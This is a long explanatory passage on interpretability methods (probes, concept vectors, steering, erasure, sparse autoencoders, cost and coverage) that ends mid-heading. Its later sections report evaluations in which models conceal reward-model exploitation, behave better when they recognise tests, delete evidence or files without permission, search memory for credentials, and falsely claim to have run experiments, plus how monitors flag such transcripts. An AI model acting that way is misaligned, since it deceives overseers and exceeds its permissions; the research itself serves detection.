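Suppose the concept appears at middle values of the first number and disappears on either side, so the gradients at two examples are (2, 0) and (−2, 0). Their average is zero. In $M$, each gradient is multiplied by itself, so the signs cancel. This leaves 4 for the first number and 0 for the second, and the method still finds the direction. The direction with the largest value in $M$ becomes the concept vector. *Efficient and accurate steering of Large Language Models through attention-guided feature learning* (2026) lists RFMs as one of five ways to extract a vector, along with the difference in means and linear regression.

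Beaglehole and colleagues trained detectors on the activations of Llama 3.1 8B. The table gives the detectors' accuracy at spotting hallucinations, false statements that a model made up. In HaluEval-Wild, the task was to sort users' questions into six types that tend to cause hallucinations.

| Detector | HaluEval | FAVA | HaluEval-Wild |
|---|---|---|---|
| RFM, all layers | 93.8% | 68.4% | 64.5% |
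| Linear regression, all layers | 92.9% | 66.1% | 63.7% |
| RFM, best layer | 91.6% | 63.9% | 70.2% |
| Linear regression, best layer | 92.0% | 62.6% | 68.6% |
| Asking Llama 3.1 8B | 60.0% | 54.3% | 39.9% |
| Asking GPT-4o | 65.2% | 66.9% | 46.2% |

The curved method, RFM, outperforms linear regression by at most 2.3 points, and on FAVA and HaluEval-Wild the differences are smaller than the uncertainty. The gap was larger when the researchers applied directions learned from questions and answers to other kinds of text. With the best single layer, RFM scored 82.0% and linear regression 78.6%, but combining all the layers removed this gap. For these concepts, at least, linear directions capture most of what an RFM can find.

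On HaluEval, the detectors scored 93.8%, compared with 60.0% for asking the model itself. *Science* published the method in February 2026, according to MIT News. UC San Diego's *A new method to steer AI output uncovers vulnerabilities and potential improvements* quotes the researchers' conclusion that "the models know more than they express in responses". The HaluEval gap is consistent with this, but the detectors had also trained on labelled examples and may have learned quirks in how the benchmark's false answers were written. GPT-4o, a 2024 model, is no longer a demanding comparison, yet it still beat the detectors for the 8-billion-parameter model on a test of truthfulness.

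Sofroniew and colleagues found a possible limit of linear methods when they searched for a lasting emotional state, one that persists while a character talks about something else. A linear classifier picked the correct emotion out of 15 between 39% and 83% of the time, depending on the type of dialogue, compared with 7% by chance. But the ordinary documents that scored highest had little emotional content, so Sofroniew and colleagues conclude that the classifier had probably learned peculiarities of its training dialogues. If the model does keep track of a lasting emotion, it may represent it non-linearly or retrieve it through attention when it is relevant.

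Successful steering is also weaker support for the hypothesis than it appears, because a direction can change behaviour in the expected way without representing the concept. Hsu and colleagues steered four models on 11 tasks, calculating the steering strength from each activation. With this method, even a random direction could produce the desired behaviour on several tasks, though usually less well than a direction from a probe. Directions learned by fine-tuning, which adjusts a model by further training, steered well but were only slightly better than random ones at detecting the concept. The vectors in Feature Stories have better support because they both represent the concept and change behaviour in the expected way.

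It is therefore safer to hypothesize that many concepts have at least one useful direction than that each has exactly one. For example, Claude Sonnet 4.5 has two directions for "angry", one for the speaker and one for the other person.

### Named concepts and sparse autoencoder features

Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) learn directions that are named afterwards. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared the two approaches on 500 concepts in Google's Gemma 2 models with 2 and 9 billion parameters. Methods that needed labelled data received 144 examples per concept, half of which contained the concept. The steering score is again a harmonic mean from 0 to 2.

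| Method | Detection (AUROC) | Steering |
|---|---|---|
| Difference in means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| SAE feature, chosen by its label | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| SAE feature, chosen with labelled examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Counting words | 0.914 | – |
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |

The difference in means beat the SAE features at both tasks, even though Wu and colleagues took the 500 concepts from the labels of those features. They partly blame the labels, which a language model wrote and which often describe particular words rather than broader ideas. When the feature was chosen using labelled examples (fourth row), detection was almost as good as with a difference in means, which supports this explanation. The detection test was also fairly easy, since counting words scored 0.914.

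Linear probes detected concepts as well as the difference in means did but steered less than half as well. One would expect this from Pahde and colleagues' work on distractors, because a classifier's direction includes whatever helps to separate the examples. Neither method steered nearly as well as asking the model to include the concept. The difference in means did far better in Feature Stories, but the scores are not comparable because Scherbakov and colleagues asked questions on the theme of each concept, whereas Wu and colleagues used general instructions. With general instructions, the model might have had to mention the Golden Gate Bridge in an unrelated answer.

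Jørgensen and Hansen argue that AxBench underestimated SAEs. They used posts from 11 Stack Exchange forums, where users tag their questions with topics such as "baseball", and looked for SAE features in the 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 that were active on posts with a given tag. These features steered the model about as well as LoRA, a common fine-tuning method, had in AxBench (0.615 on average), but less well than prompting.

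This shows that some SAE features have much more influence than their original labels suggested. But Jørgensen and Hansen kept only the 50 best matches from those that passed their filters, so we can't conclude that an SAE has a good feature for whatever concept someone needs. Their topics may also have been easier, since prompting scored higher on them too. They describe steering with features as controlled damage to the model, and consider it useful in research for confirming what a feature represents, rather than in products.

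Named vectors are better when somebody knows which concept to look for, as with race in the mortgage experiment. But Feldhus and Kopf (2025), in *Interpreting Language Models Through Concept Descriptions*, note that a fixed list can miss concepts the model has learned. An engineer who tests Thompson's application for suspicion, race and occupation would miss an effect of the word "motorcycle".

An SAE might have a feature for motorcycle loans even if nobody specified that concept in advance. The engineer could find it by listing the features that are active on the application, but would still have to work out what it means. Feldhus and Kopf report that descriptions written by language models are often too broad and change with the prompt. An early test on GPT-2 XL used descriptions of single neurons rather than SAE features, and scored them by how well a second model could predict each neuron's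 activity from its description. Only about 1,000 of 307,200 descriptions scored at least 0.8 out of 1. An engineer who finds no feature for motorcycles could still write a few hundred matched applications, with and without a motorcycle, and compute the vector directly.

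## Detecting a concept versus showing that the model uses it

Suppose the engineer at Thompson's bank builds the motorcycle vector, and it picks out every application for a motorcycle loan. That doesn't show that the motorcycle counted against Thompson. Imagine an activation with two numbers, where the first is 1 for a motorcycle loan and 0 otherwise, and the second is a score for credit history. The rest of the network computes the logit for "approve" as twice the second number. A probe that reads the first number always identifies motorcycle loans correctly, but changing that number never changes a decision. The information may still be useful elsewhere, for example when the model writes the letter to the applicant.

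### Control tasks and erasure

*Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) introduced the comparison with a second probe trained on random labels. For a real task such as identifying parts of speech, the control task gives each word a random label that stays the same wherever the word appears, so the probe has to memorise the labels. Selectivity is the accuracy on the real task minus the accuracy on the control task. A probe that scores 97% on the real task and 95% on the control has a selectivity of 2 percentage points, so its high accuracy is weak evidence that the model's representations encode parts of speech.

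A control has to account for the shortcut that a probe might take. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses probes to predict whether an activation from a model's written reasoning will recover the right answer when patched into another run. Activations from early in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could score well by recognising position alone. The paper's controls therefore shuffle labels only among activations from the same position. In Llama 3.1 8B, the real probes beat these controls by an average of 0.28 AUROC.

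The motorcycle probe would pass both tests, because the information really is in the activation. To find out whether a model needs a property, researchers try to remove it and see what happens to the model's behaviour. The usual way is to delete the probe's direction $w$, scaled to length 1:

$$h' = h-(h\cdot w)\,w$$

*Refit the Probe* (Jiang, 2026) shows that deleting the direction a probe reads often leaves the property in place. Suppose an activation stores a property $y$ twice, as $(y, y)$, and the probe reads the first copy. Deleting that direction leaves $(0, y)$, and a new probe can still read $y$ perfectly. If the model uses the first copy, its performance collapses even though the information is still there. If it uses the second, its performance doesn't change, and the researcher wrongly concludes that the model doesn't need the property.

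Jiang found both patterns in small models. In a transformer that tracked how deeply brackets were nested, deleting one direction reduced the model's accuracy by close to a third, but a new probe still scored 1.000. A pretrained model that tracked whether a string had an odd or even number of ones lost only 0.02% of its accuracy after one deletion.

Amnesic probing, a more thorough procedure that Elazar and colleagues used in 2021, deletes a direction, trains a new probe, deletes that probe's direction too, and repeats until no linear probe beats chance. The odd-or-even model lost almost all its accuracy under this procedure. Across the tests on pretrained models, full erasure reduced accuracy by a relative 71% and 89% in the two models, while deleting the same number of random directions reduced it by less than 3%.

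Erasure can still mislead because a property that the model stores non-linearly may survive it. Erasure also removes anything that helps to predict the property, and comparing it with erasing random directions doesn't control for this. For example, erasing "janitor" from loan applications would remove much of the information about income.

### Capacity, responsiveness and alignment

Shafran and Geva (2026), in *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment*, asked why a direction that detects a concept may do little when added to an activation. They represent a concept by the tokens that express it, such as "cannot" and "won't" for refusal, and measure the total probability $P_c$ of those tokens. For a small step $v$ from an activation $h$, the change in this probability is approximately a product of three factors:

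$$\Delta P_c\approx\underbrace{\sigma_p(J_h v)}_{\text{capacity}}\times\underbrace{\sigma_p(r_c)}_{\text{responsiveness}}\times\underbrace{\text{Corr}_p(r_c,\,J_h v)}_{\text{alignment}}$$

$J_h$ is a table of the gradients of each logit with respect to each number in the activation, so $J_h v$ lists how far the step moves each token's logit. The list $r_c$ has a 1 for each of the concept's tokens and a 0 for every other token. $\sigma_p$ and $\text{Corr}_p$ are the standard deviation and correlation across the vocabulary, with each token weighted by its current probability.

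Capacity measures how unevenly the step moves the logits, since raising them all by the same amount would leave the probabilities unchanged. Responsiveness equals $\sqrt{P_c(1-P_c)}$, which is close to zero when the concept's tokens are almost impossible or almost certain and peaks at 0.5 when their probability is one half. Alignment runs from −1 to 1 and measures whether the step favours the concept's tokens over the others.

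In an invented example, the bank's model is about to describe Thompson's income and has three possible next words, of which only "implausible" expresses suspicion. The engineer tries two directions that both detect suspicion.

| | Probability | Logit change, direction A | Logit change, direction B |
|---|---|---|---|
| "implausible" | 0.2 | 3 | 1 |
| "high" | 0.4 | 2 | 3 |
| "stable" | 0.4 | 0 | 0 |
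| **Capacity** | | 1.20 | 1.36 |
| **Responsiveness** | | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| **Alignment** | | 0.67 | −0.15 |
| **Product** | | 0.32 | −0.08 |

A step of 0.1 along direction A raises the probability of "implausible" from 0.20 to about 0.23. The same step along B lowers it to about 0.19. B has more capacity and also raises the logit for "implausible", but it raises the logit for "high" even more, so the softmax gives "implausible" a smaller share of the probability. TCAV measures the effect on one logit at a time, so it would count both directions as raising suspicion.

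The effect depends as much on context as on direction. If "implausible" started with a probability of 0.0001, responsiveness would be 0.01, and with the other factors unchanged, direction A would have one-fortieth of its current effect.

### Tests on 50 concepts

Shafran and Geva tested the formula on Gemma 2 9B, Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Mistral 7B. They built directions for 50 concepts, using both linear probes and the difference in means.

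They found that very few directions have much capacity. For a typical activation, the output was sensitive to an effective number of 23 to 47 directions, about 1% of the number of dimensions in the residual stream. The difference in means had 26% more capacity than a linear probe. Context also limited what steering could do. As long as the text stayed fluent, about 94.5% of the probability that steering added went to tokens already among the most likely 2.5%.

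The best direction for promoting a concept changed from one text to another. In most of the models, the best directions for the same concept in two texts had a cosine below 0.2, so they were at least 78 degrees apart. A fixed vector is therefore a compromise, and may work on one text and fail on another.

To see how the factors combine, Shafran and Geva steered the models on 16,000 passages from the web and compared cases in the top and bottom quarters of each factor. Low capacity cut the effect on the concept's probability by 84%, and low responsiveness cut it by 95%. When alignment was low, steering towards a concept could suppress it. Part of this follows from the formula, since a product must shrink when one factor does. The experiment also showed that the formula describes real interventions and that all eight combinations of high and low factors occur in ordinary text.

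The position where a vector is added can change how much it affects the output. Researchers used the prompt "Box A is blue. Box B is green. Box A's color is", added a vector for green at different positions, and calculated the effect on the probability that the next word would be "green". Adding the vector at the word "green" had 3.2 times the effect of adding it at the last position, seven tokens later. The last position had over three times the capacity of earlier ones, but its alignment was only 0.14, compared with 0.88 at "green".

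They then used these findings to build causal probes, which are linear probes restricted to directions with high capacity (128 of them in the main comparison). The median steering score of causal probes was higher than that of ordinary probes by 118% in Gemma, 57% in Qwen, 23% in Mistral and 17% in Llama, while median detection accuracy fell from 93.8% to 90.4%. Ordinary probes evidently rely partly on directions that help with detection but hardly affect the output. However, causal probes often steered only about as well as the difference in means, so an engineer who just wants to steer gains little from the extra work.

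The formula as Shafran and Geva use it measures whether a model *expresses* a concept, but a lending model could act on ethnicity without making any word about ethnicity more likely. To study this case, the engineer would set $r_c$ to 1 for "deny" and 0 for everything else, and take $v$ from the vector for ethnicity.

### Directions that detect but do not steer

The gap between detection and steering can be very large. *The Geometry of Representational Failures in Vision Language Models* (Savietto, Campbell and colleagues, 2026) used computer-generated shapes to make vectors for six colours, then tested them on 60 real photographs. For a photograph of a red rose, for example, the researchers removed the part of each activation that lay along "red", added the same amount along "blue", and asked the model what colour the rose was. The table shows how often the model named the new colour in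 300 such attempts.

| Vector | Qwen2.5-VL 7B | InternVL2.5 8B | Gemma 3 12B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probe | 3.7% | 61.1% | 3.7% |
| Probe, restricted to shared colour and shape directions | 32.2% | 92.0% | 16.3% |
| Average activation for the colour, minus the overall average | 84.7% | 88.4% | 95.7% |

Savietto and colleagues suspect that the probes learned shortcuts that separate the training images but that the model doesn't use. This would fit Pahde and colleagues' work on distractors. But the comparison is imperfect, because the probes learned from scenes with several objects and the averages came from images with only one.

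Steering with a difference in means can fail too. Galeone, Ettorre and colleagues (2026), in *Perfect Detection, Failed Control*, asked a 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model about real places and invented ones, such as the capital of "Norlandia". From layer 5 onwards, a probe separated the two perfectly. Adding the difference in means to the model's activations should have made it more willing to admit that it didn't know, but it invented more answers instead. The direction that did produce refusals was almost at right angles to the directions that detected invented places.

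For another behaviour in the same model, one direction worked for both detecting and steering. It separated answers in plain JSON, a data format, from answers wrapped in code markers, and adding it removed the markers every time. Galeone and colleagues had hoped that the angle between a detecting and a steering direction would predict which behaviours people can steer. It didn't, so engineers still have to test each behaviour.

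In *On Reasoning Correctness Directions* by Nwadike, Zuhri and colleagues (2026), even vectors optimised for steering failed to improve accuracy reliably. The researchers trained a 3-million-parameter transformer on a number puzzle in which a player combines six numbers to reach a target and can back out of dead ends. By the end of the model's reasoning, probes could predict whether it would get the answer right, with an AUROC of about 0.94. Steering towards "correct" helped about as often as it hurt. In one of the best results from steering attention heads, it corrected 5 of 256 answers and made 4 correct ones wrong.

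One likely reason is that a signal that something is going wrong doesn't specify the right move. The model might still use the signal, for instance to decide when to back out, and steering did change how often it backed out. So when steering a concept fails to improve an answer, that is weak evidence that the model ignores the concept. How well steering works also depends on the kind of concept. In *Causal Probing for Internal Visual Representations in Multimodal Large Language Models*, Deng, Ju and colleagues (2026) steered six image-and-text models and got them to name the intended emotion 75% of the time at the best layer, but an abstract concept such as justice only 25% of the time.

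### Function vectors and stable concepts

Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson (2026), in *Causality ≠ Invariance*, found that a vector can stay the same across many kinds of text without being the one the model uses. They studied seven relations between words, such as "opposite of", in Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 models with up to 72 billion parameters. Each relation appeared in English questions, in questions in another language, and in multiple-choice questions.

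For *function vectors*, they chose attention heads by their effect, looking for those whose output from a normal prompt restored the right answer when inserted into a prompt with scrambled examples. For what they call *concept vectors*, a narrower use of the term than usual, they chose heads by stability, looking for those whose outputs were similar whenever two prompts shared a relation, whatever the format. The top 20 heads of each kind had at most four in common in any model.

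To compare the vectors, the researchers used prompts that mixed two tasks, finding opposites and translating into French. Given "salty", Llama 3.1 70B favored the French translation and gave the opposite, "sweet", a probability of 2%. The table shows which tokens gained most when the researchers added a vector for "opposite of".

| Source of the vector | Function vector | Format-stable vector |
|---|---|---|
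| English questions | "sweet", +56 points | "sweet", +49 points |
| French questions | "su" and "dou", the starts of French words for sweet, +31 and +27 points | "sweet", +54 points |
| Multiple-choice questions | An opening bracket, +53 points | "sweet", +35 points |

The function vectors encode the format along with the relation. The format-stable vectors encode the relation more cleanly but usually have less effect, and they did almost nothing when the prompt contained no examples of the relation. Opiełka and colleagues suggest that these vectors may help the model recognise a task that other heads carry out, or may belong to a backup mechanism. For the bank, a suspicion vector that works on emails, forms and chats may be an excellent detector without driving decisions on the loan form, so the engineer has to test it on that form.

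### Whether steering is natural

Steering also has a weakness, because it may push a model into states that the model never reaches by itself. If it does, the result is weak evidence of how the model normally produces its outputs.

Shih, Winnicki and Darve (2026), in *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?*, measured how far steering goes beyond natural changes in activations. They gave Llama 3.1 8B ten English words with Spanish translations, either correctly paired or scrambled, and used a function vector to restore translation after the scrambled examples. For comparison, they copied in the activations from the correct prompt at every remaining layer. The vector achieved 82% of the effect of copying, but it was 26 times as long as the natural difference between the two prompts' activations. When scaled to the length of that difference, it achieved 2%. In Qwen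 2.5 7B, on a past-tense task, the vector was 77 times the natural length and achieved 54%. A vector for a different task did at least as well.

The researchers had picked these two settings because steering worked well there. Copying the natural activation at the steered layer alone also had almost no effect, so the model may build up the task across several layers or positions. In that case, no natural-sized change at one point could have worked.

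*Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) shows how a large effect can be an artefact. In its example, one unit in a network computes $h_1+h_2-h_3-h_4$ and outputs zero if the result is negative.

| Activation | Value | Result for this unit |
|---|---|---|
| Class A, two natural cases | (1, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 1, 1, 0) | 0 and 0 |
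| Class B, two natural cases | (0, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1, 1) | −1 and −2 |
| Difference in means, A minus B | (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5) | |
| First class B case plus the difference | (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5) | 0.5 |

The unit is inactive for every natural input. Adding the difference in means to the first case from class B activates it, and this alone changes the network's decision to A. A researcher would see the expected change in behaviour and attribute it to a mechanism that the network never uses.

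The mortgage experiment is open to this objection, since Tripathy and Buckmann enlarged the racial difference 40 times before it overturned decisions. But steering doesn't always require such a large change. In Galeone and colleagues' study, the direction that removed code markers worked at 0.6% of the length of an activation. Grant and colleagues point out that an unnatural change is harmless for many purposes if the unnatural part doesn't affect later layers. *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (2026) addresses the objection by moving an activation along the curved surface that natural activations occupy instead of in a straight line.

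Shih and colleagues also trained a 7-billion-parameter model to follow a sequence of moves and write down the state after each one. They then edited the activation at a written state so that it stood for a different state, leaving the text unchanged. The model applied the next move to the *edited* state 80% of the time in one version of the task and 91% in another, compared with about 2% after random edits of the same kind. When the researchers changed the next move, the result changed to match, which could not happen if the edit only pushed the model towards one fixed answer.

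### When "because" is justified

Different claims about a concept C need different evidence:

| Claim | Evidence |
|---|---|
| The activations contain information about C | A probe works on new texts and clearly beats a suitable control |
| This direction can change decisions | Steering works better than random and related directions of the same length |
| The model relies on C in decisions of this kind | Changing C by a natural amount changes decisions, or erasing it does, after a new probe has confirmed the erasure |
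| The model decided this case because of C | Changing only C, by a natural amount and in this case, changes the decision |

Thompson would learn about his own application only from the last of these. Suppose the bank's model denies the version that says "Caucasian" and approves the one that says "African American". The word evidently changed the decision. To show that the model's *representation of ethnicity* did so, the engineer would patch only that part of the activation from one run into the other. This should flip the decision in either direction, while patching the parts for occupation or neighbourhood should not. If the engineer then holds the ethnicity part fixed, changing the word should no longer change the decision.

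Passing these tests would justify saying that the model denied the loan because of ethnicity, but not that ethnicity was the only cause. With a better credit score, Thompson might have got the loan anyway. Failing the tests would not rule out ethnicity as a cause. If suspicion about his income was enough for a denial by itself, changing ethnicity would not change the decision, even if ethnicity was also enough. The engineer would have to change both together to find out.

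## Cost, access and coverage in the largest models

To show that Thompson's ethnicity changed the decision, an engineer has to run the model repeatedly with edited activations. The engineer can do this with a 12-billion-parameter open model on the bank's own computers. If the bank rents a much larger closed model, the calculations may cost too much, the engineer may have no access to the activations, the results may take too long to interpret, and the method may miss the concept that mattered. A method can handle one of these problems well and another badly, although people call all four a problem of "scale". For example, concept vectors take almost no computing to read but cover only the concepts someone has listed.

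### Computing cost

Consider a hypothetical model with 80 layers of 64 heads that reads 100,000 tokens, roughly the length of a novel. Each head has an attention weight for every pair of positions, so the total is

$$80\times 64\times 100{,}000^2\approx 5\times 10^{13}$$

Half of these weights are always zero, because a position can't attend to later ones. Storing the rest at two bytes each would take about 50 terabytes, and doubling the length of the text would quadruple that.

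Fast attention code, such as the widely used FlashAttention, never stores the weights. It works through the text in blocks and, for each position, keeps a running total of the exponentials and a running sum of the values, each multiplied by its exponential. In the earlier example, "janitor", the income figure and "Dayton" had exponentials of 7.39, 2.72 and 1. The code would multiply the three values by these numbers, add the results and, at the end, divide by the total of the exponentials, 11.11. The output is the same, but the weight of 0.67 for "janitor" never appears as a separate number. Anyone who wants an attention map has to use slower code or recompute the weights.

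Few questions require all of them. The table assumes that each activation has 8,192 numbers.

| What the engineer stores for 100,000 tokens | Memory |
|---|---|
| Attention weights of all heads | 51 terabytes |
| Attention weights of one head | 10 gigabytes |
| Attention weights of all heads at the last token | 1 gigabyte |
| Activations at one layer | 1.6 gigabytes |
| Scores for one concept at one layer | 0.2 megabytes |

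Reading one concept vector takes about 16,000 operations per token. A model with 70 billion parameters needs about 140 billion operations to process the same token, so reading even 1,000 concepts at all 80 layers would add less than 1% to the model's computation. In Feature Stories, making a vector cost $0.48 for each pair of opposites. TCAV scores take more computation because they require a gradient for every input, although E-TCAV avoids some of that work.

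Open-ended descriptions require far more computation. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) at Anthropic trained pairs of networks. One network describes an activation in words, and the other rebuilds the activation from that description. For a 27-billion-parameter Gemma 3 model, the main stage of training took a day and a half on 16 high-end processors. Each description is about 500 tokens long, so describing every activation at one layer for a 100,000-token text would take about 50 million tokens. The researchers consider the method impractical for texts longer than about 10,000 tokens.

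### Access to weights and activations

Most users of closed models see the output text but not the weights or activations. If the bank rents such a model, its engineer, like Thompson, can change a word in the application and compare the answers, but can't read a concept vector or patch a head. Building the vector in an open model doesn't solve this, because the same direction generally means something else in another model's activations.

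A provider could build concept vectors for customers without publishing the weights. Its interface could accept a customer's examples of a concept, build the vector and return a score with each answer. To find out whether the model uses the concept, the customer would also need to steer or erase the concept. Even then, the customer would have to trust that the provider ran the right calculation on the right model. An independent auditor with direct access could check this, if the audited version is the one the bank uses.

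Outside reviewers often don't reproduce a developer's results. *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, from the Centre for AI Security and Safety at the Norwegian research institute Simula, reviews the system card for two Claude models, which is the developer's technical report on their abilities and safety tests. Its stated aim was to assess the transparency and verifiability of the documentation rather than the models. Such a review can find gaps in the reporting, but it can't reproduce a result. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues did release training code and trained networks for several open models, so outsiders can test the method on those models.

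### Labelling by machine

Luger and colleagues used HeadVis to study four attention heads in detail, while Llama 3.1 405B has 16,128. Features are even more numerous, and *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) describes training up to 30 million of them for Claude 3.5 Haiku. Labelling 30 million features by hand, at one minute each, would take one person about 250 working years.

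Researchers therefore have a language model write the labels from the texts that activate each feature most, and Feldhus and Kopf describe several ways to score them. The most common is the prediction test that few of the GPT-2 XL descriptions did well on. A high score can reflect the second model's skill at guessing rather than the label's accuracy. Other tests check whether the feature responds more to new texts that match the label, or whether steering the model with the feature changes the output as the label implies. A label such as "motorcycle loans" could pass the first of these and fail the second if the feature is active on texts about such loans but makes the model write about risk when added.

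A method called MAPS analyzes attention heads using the model's weights. It calculates which tokens a head promotes when it copies from each token in the vocabulary, and measures how well the results match a relation such as country to capital. The method requires no example texts, but it doesn't explain why the head attends to a particular word.

Labels for individual parts still don't explain how the parts work together. Ameisen and colleagues replaced a model's MLPs with features and drew a graph of how the features influenced one another on a single prompt. Even a short prompt can produce millions of connections. Pruning typically removed nine-tenths of the nodes and lost 20% of the explained behaviour, but often still left hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of connections. The researchers also took attention weights as given, so the graphs don't explain them. For an 18-layer model,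 the version with features in place of the MLPs predicted the same next token as the original on only 50% of test prompts. The researchers added correction terms to make each graph match the original output, but these terms are themselves unexplained.

### What a list of concepts leaves out

Suppose an activation is (0, 0, 5), and an engineer has a vector (1, 0, 0) for ethnicity and a vector (0, 1, 0) for occupation. Both scores are zero, even though the activation has a component of 5 in the third dimension. Adding more concept vectors reduces this problem, but the scores never show what the vectors miss.

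Measuring how much of the activation remains unexplained helps only a little, because even a small remainder can matter. The second network used Fraser-Taliente and colleagues' descriptions to reproduce 60% to 80% of the variation in activations. In the mortgage experiment, the natural difference between the two groups of names was about 1% of the length of an activation. Measures of variation use squared lengths, so this difference accounts for only about 0.01% of the variation. A description could therefore reproduce 99% of the variation without mentioning race.

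A better test is to hide something in a model and see whether a method finds it. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku trained on invented research about the biases of reward models, which score a model's answers during training. Further training taught it to exploit 47 of these biases and conceal that it was doing so. For instance, it added chocolate to recipes. An AI agent then had to find the common cause of this odd behaviour.

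A sparse autoencoder trained on general text had features for individual quirks, such as chocolate in recipes, but none for reward-model bias, and it did not reliably help the agent. The agent could find the cause with the natural language descriptions, even without access to the training data. The choice of layer mattered, since descriptions from two-thirds of the way through the model mentioned specific biases but not reward models.

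The descriptions also contain invented details: one for a text about a dynasty might name a king whom the text never mentions. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues put more trust in themes that recur across neighbouring tokens. If a description mentioned motorcycles, the bank's engineer would have a reason to build a motorcycle vector and test it.

### Long reasoning and many-step runs

Agents plan, write code and call other programs over thousands of tokens, so a concept can matter briefly and then disappear. To save compute, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues described only 50 random tokens from each response when checking whether Claude Opus 4.6 recognised that it was being tested. If the relevant passage makes up 1% of a response, 50 random tokens miss it 61% of the time. In a blackmail scenario, this method detected less awareness of the test than the model had expressed openly in writing. Sampling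 was only part of the reason, since even descriptions of tokens right next to the written remark didn't mention a test.

Reading every token instead produces too many alarms. Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Mythos Preview (2026) describes a system that recorded each feature's highest activation in a transcript and flagged the transcript if that peak was in the top 1% relative to a reference set. With 100 independent features, that rule would flag 63% of ordinary transcripts. Longer transcripts also tend to have higher peaks. Anthropic used Claude to group the flagged transcripts and remove uninteresting ones, such as those where the model was only reading about a feature's concept. People then reviewed the most worrying groups.

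Finding a cause is harder still, because each token an agent writes becomes part of its next input, as do the results from other programs. The model also usually picks tokens at random according to their probabilities, so two runs from the same prompt can diverge early. An engineer who edits an activation at step 3 may need many complete runs to tell whether the edit changed what happened at step 300.

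### Concept readings in model assessments

Anthropic has used concept vectors to check whether a model behaves well only because it recognises that it is being tested. Its *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* (September 2025) reports experiments that suppressed vectors for this recognition. One vector came from contrasting a prompt that described a simulated test with one that described a conversation with a user. The table shows how often the model took harmful actions, such as deleting evidence of misconduct.

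| Test | Model mentioned being tested | Harmful actions, normal | Harmful actions, vectors suppressed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented temptations | Over 80% | 0% | 0% to 9%, depending on the vector |
| Sabotaging research | 100% | 0% | Up to a few percent |
| Financial crimes | 10% | 0% | 0% |

On the first test, suppressing ten random features at the same strength produced no harmful actions, so the effect was not just due to disturbing the model. Anthropic could not rule out that the vectors also contained something about ethical behaviour. In an earlier version of the model, related features only weakly predicted which unedited responses would be harmful. The experiments therefore support the limited claim that recognising tests accounts for part of the model's good behaviour on some of them. In June 2026, Anthropic reported that the internal representations of Claude Sonnet 5 also appeared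 to largely distinguish tests from real use.

The assessment of Mythos Preview shows that the meaning of a reading can depend heavily on the task. In Claude Sonnet 4.5, steering towards "calm" eliminated blackmail. In an early version of Mythos Preview, steering towards "peaceful" or "relaxed" made the model deliberate less and take more destructive actions, such as deleting files without permission. Steering towards frustration had the opposite effect.

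A feature for unsafe code was equally hard to interpret. In one run, the model searched a computer's memory for passwords and other credentials it lacked. Suppressing the feature made the model complete the task by ordinary means. Amplifying it also reduced the searching, because the model refused to continue. Anthropic could not have determined from a high reading alone whether the feature was increasing the searching or reducing it.

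By September 2026, the assessments relied more on open-ended descriptions. For Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) describes an AI investigator that compared such descriptions with what the model wrote. In one case, the model told a user that a game strategy "wins decisively" in its runs, although it could not run the game. The descriptions at that point referred to inventing an experiment. Anthropic found no sign of significant misalignment in this analysis. However, the investigator saw only transcripts that other monitoring had already flagged, so the analysis could help explain known problems but was not a search for new ones. The activations also came from an early version of the model.

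### The debate over pragmatic interpretability

In December 2025, Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team explained in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* why it had stopped trying to fully reverse-engineer networks. It now chooses a practical problem, tries the simplest methods first and measures whether they work. The team changed its approach partly because it was disappointed with sparse autoencoders. It had spent much of 2024 making the autoencoders reproduce activations more accurately, without learning how accurate they needed to be. It had also expected classifiers built from autoencoder features to hold up better on unfamiliar data, but they mostly did not. The team still considers sparse autoencoders useful for discovering unexpected concepts.

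The team also argued that most existing techniques work poorly on large models, long reasoning and agents. In its main example of the new approach, the Sonnet 4.5 assessment, a vector from a single pair of prompts worked well, and sparse autoencoders did no better.

Leo Gao of OpenAI defended the older goal in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*. Gao argues that understanding why a safety method works makes it easier to predict when it will fail, especially on future models that differ from today's. Gao also points to progress since 2022, when an explanation of one simple behaviour involved more than two dozen attention heads, each with 64 channels. Gao's team has since explained behaviours of similar complexity with about six channels and neurons. But it used small models trained from scratch to have few connections, and Gao accepts that this approach can't itself scale to the largest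 models.

Other critics object to choosing research by its expected use. A comment on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* notes that Newton and Darwin could hardly have predicted how their theories would change the world. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* (2026) warns that a focus on practical task scores can displace understanding. Orgad, Barez and colleagues are closer to DeepMind's position in *Interpretability Can Be Actionable*, which proposes judging findings by the concrete decisions they make possible.

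The strongest objection to Gao's goal concerns coverage. A commenter on *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* argues that answering even one question with certainty requires showing that no hidden structure anywhere in the model changes the answer. That seems out of reach for a model with hundreds of billions of parameters. The pragmatic approach avoids this problem because its claims are narrower. An engineer could establish by direct testing that Thompson's ethnicity changed the bank's decision, but could not establish that they had found everything in the application that counted against him.

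## Medical uses and their evidence

Doctors already agree on many of the findings that should count in a diagnosis. Grading guidelines list the abnormalities that define each stage of an eye disease, and radiologists can outline a disease on an X-ray. Researchers can compare a model's concept scores or heatmaps with these standards. A match makes an explanation plausible, but the model may still have reached its diagnosis in another way.

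### Concept scores for diabetic retinopathy

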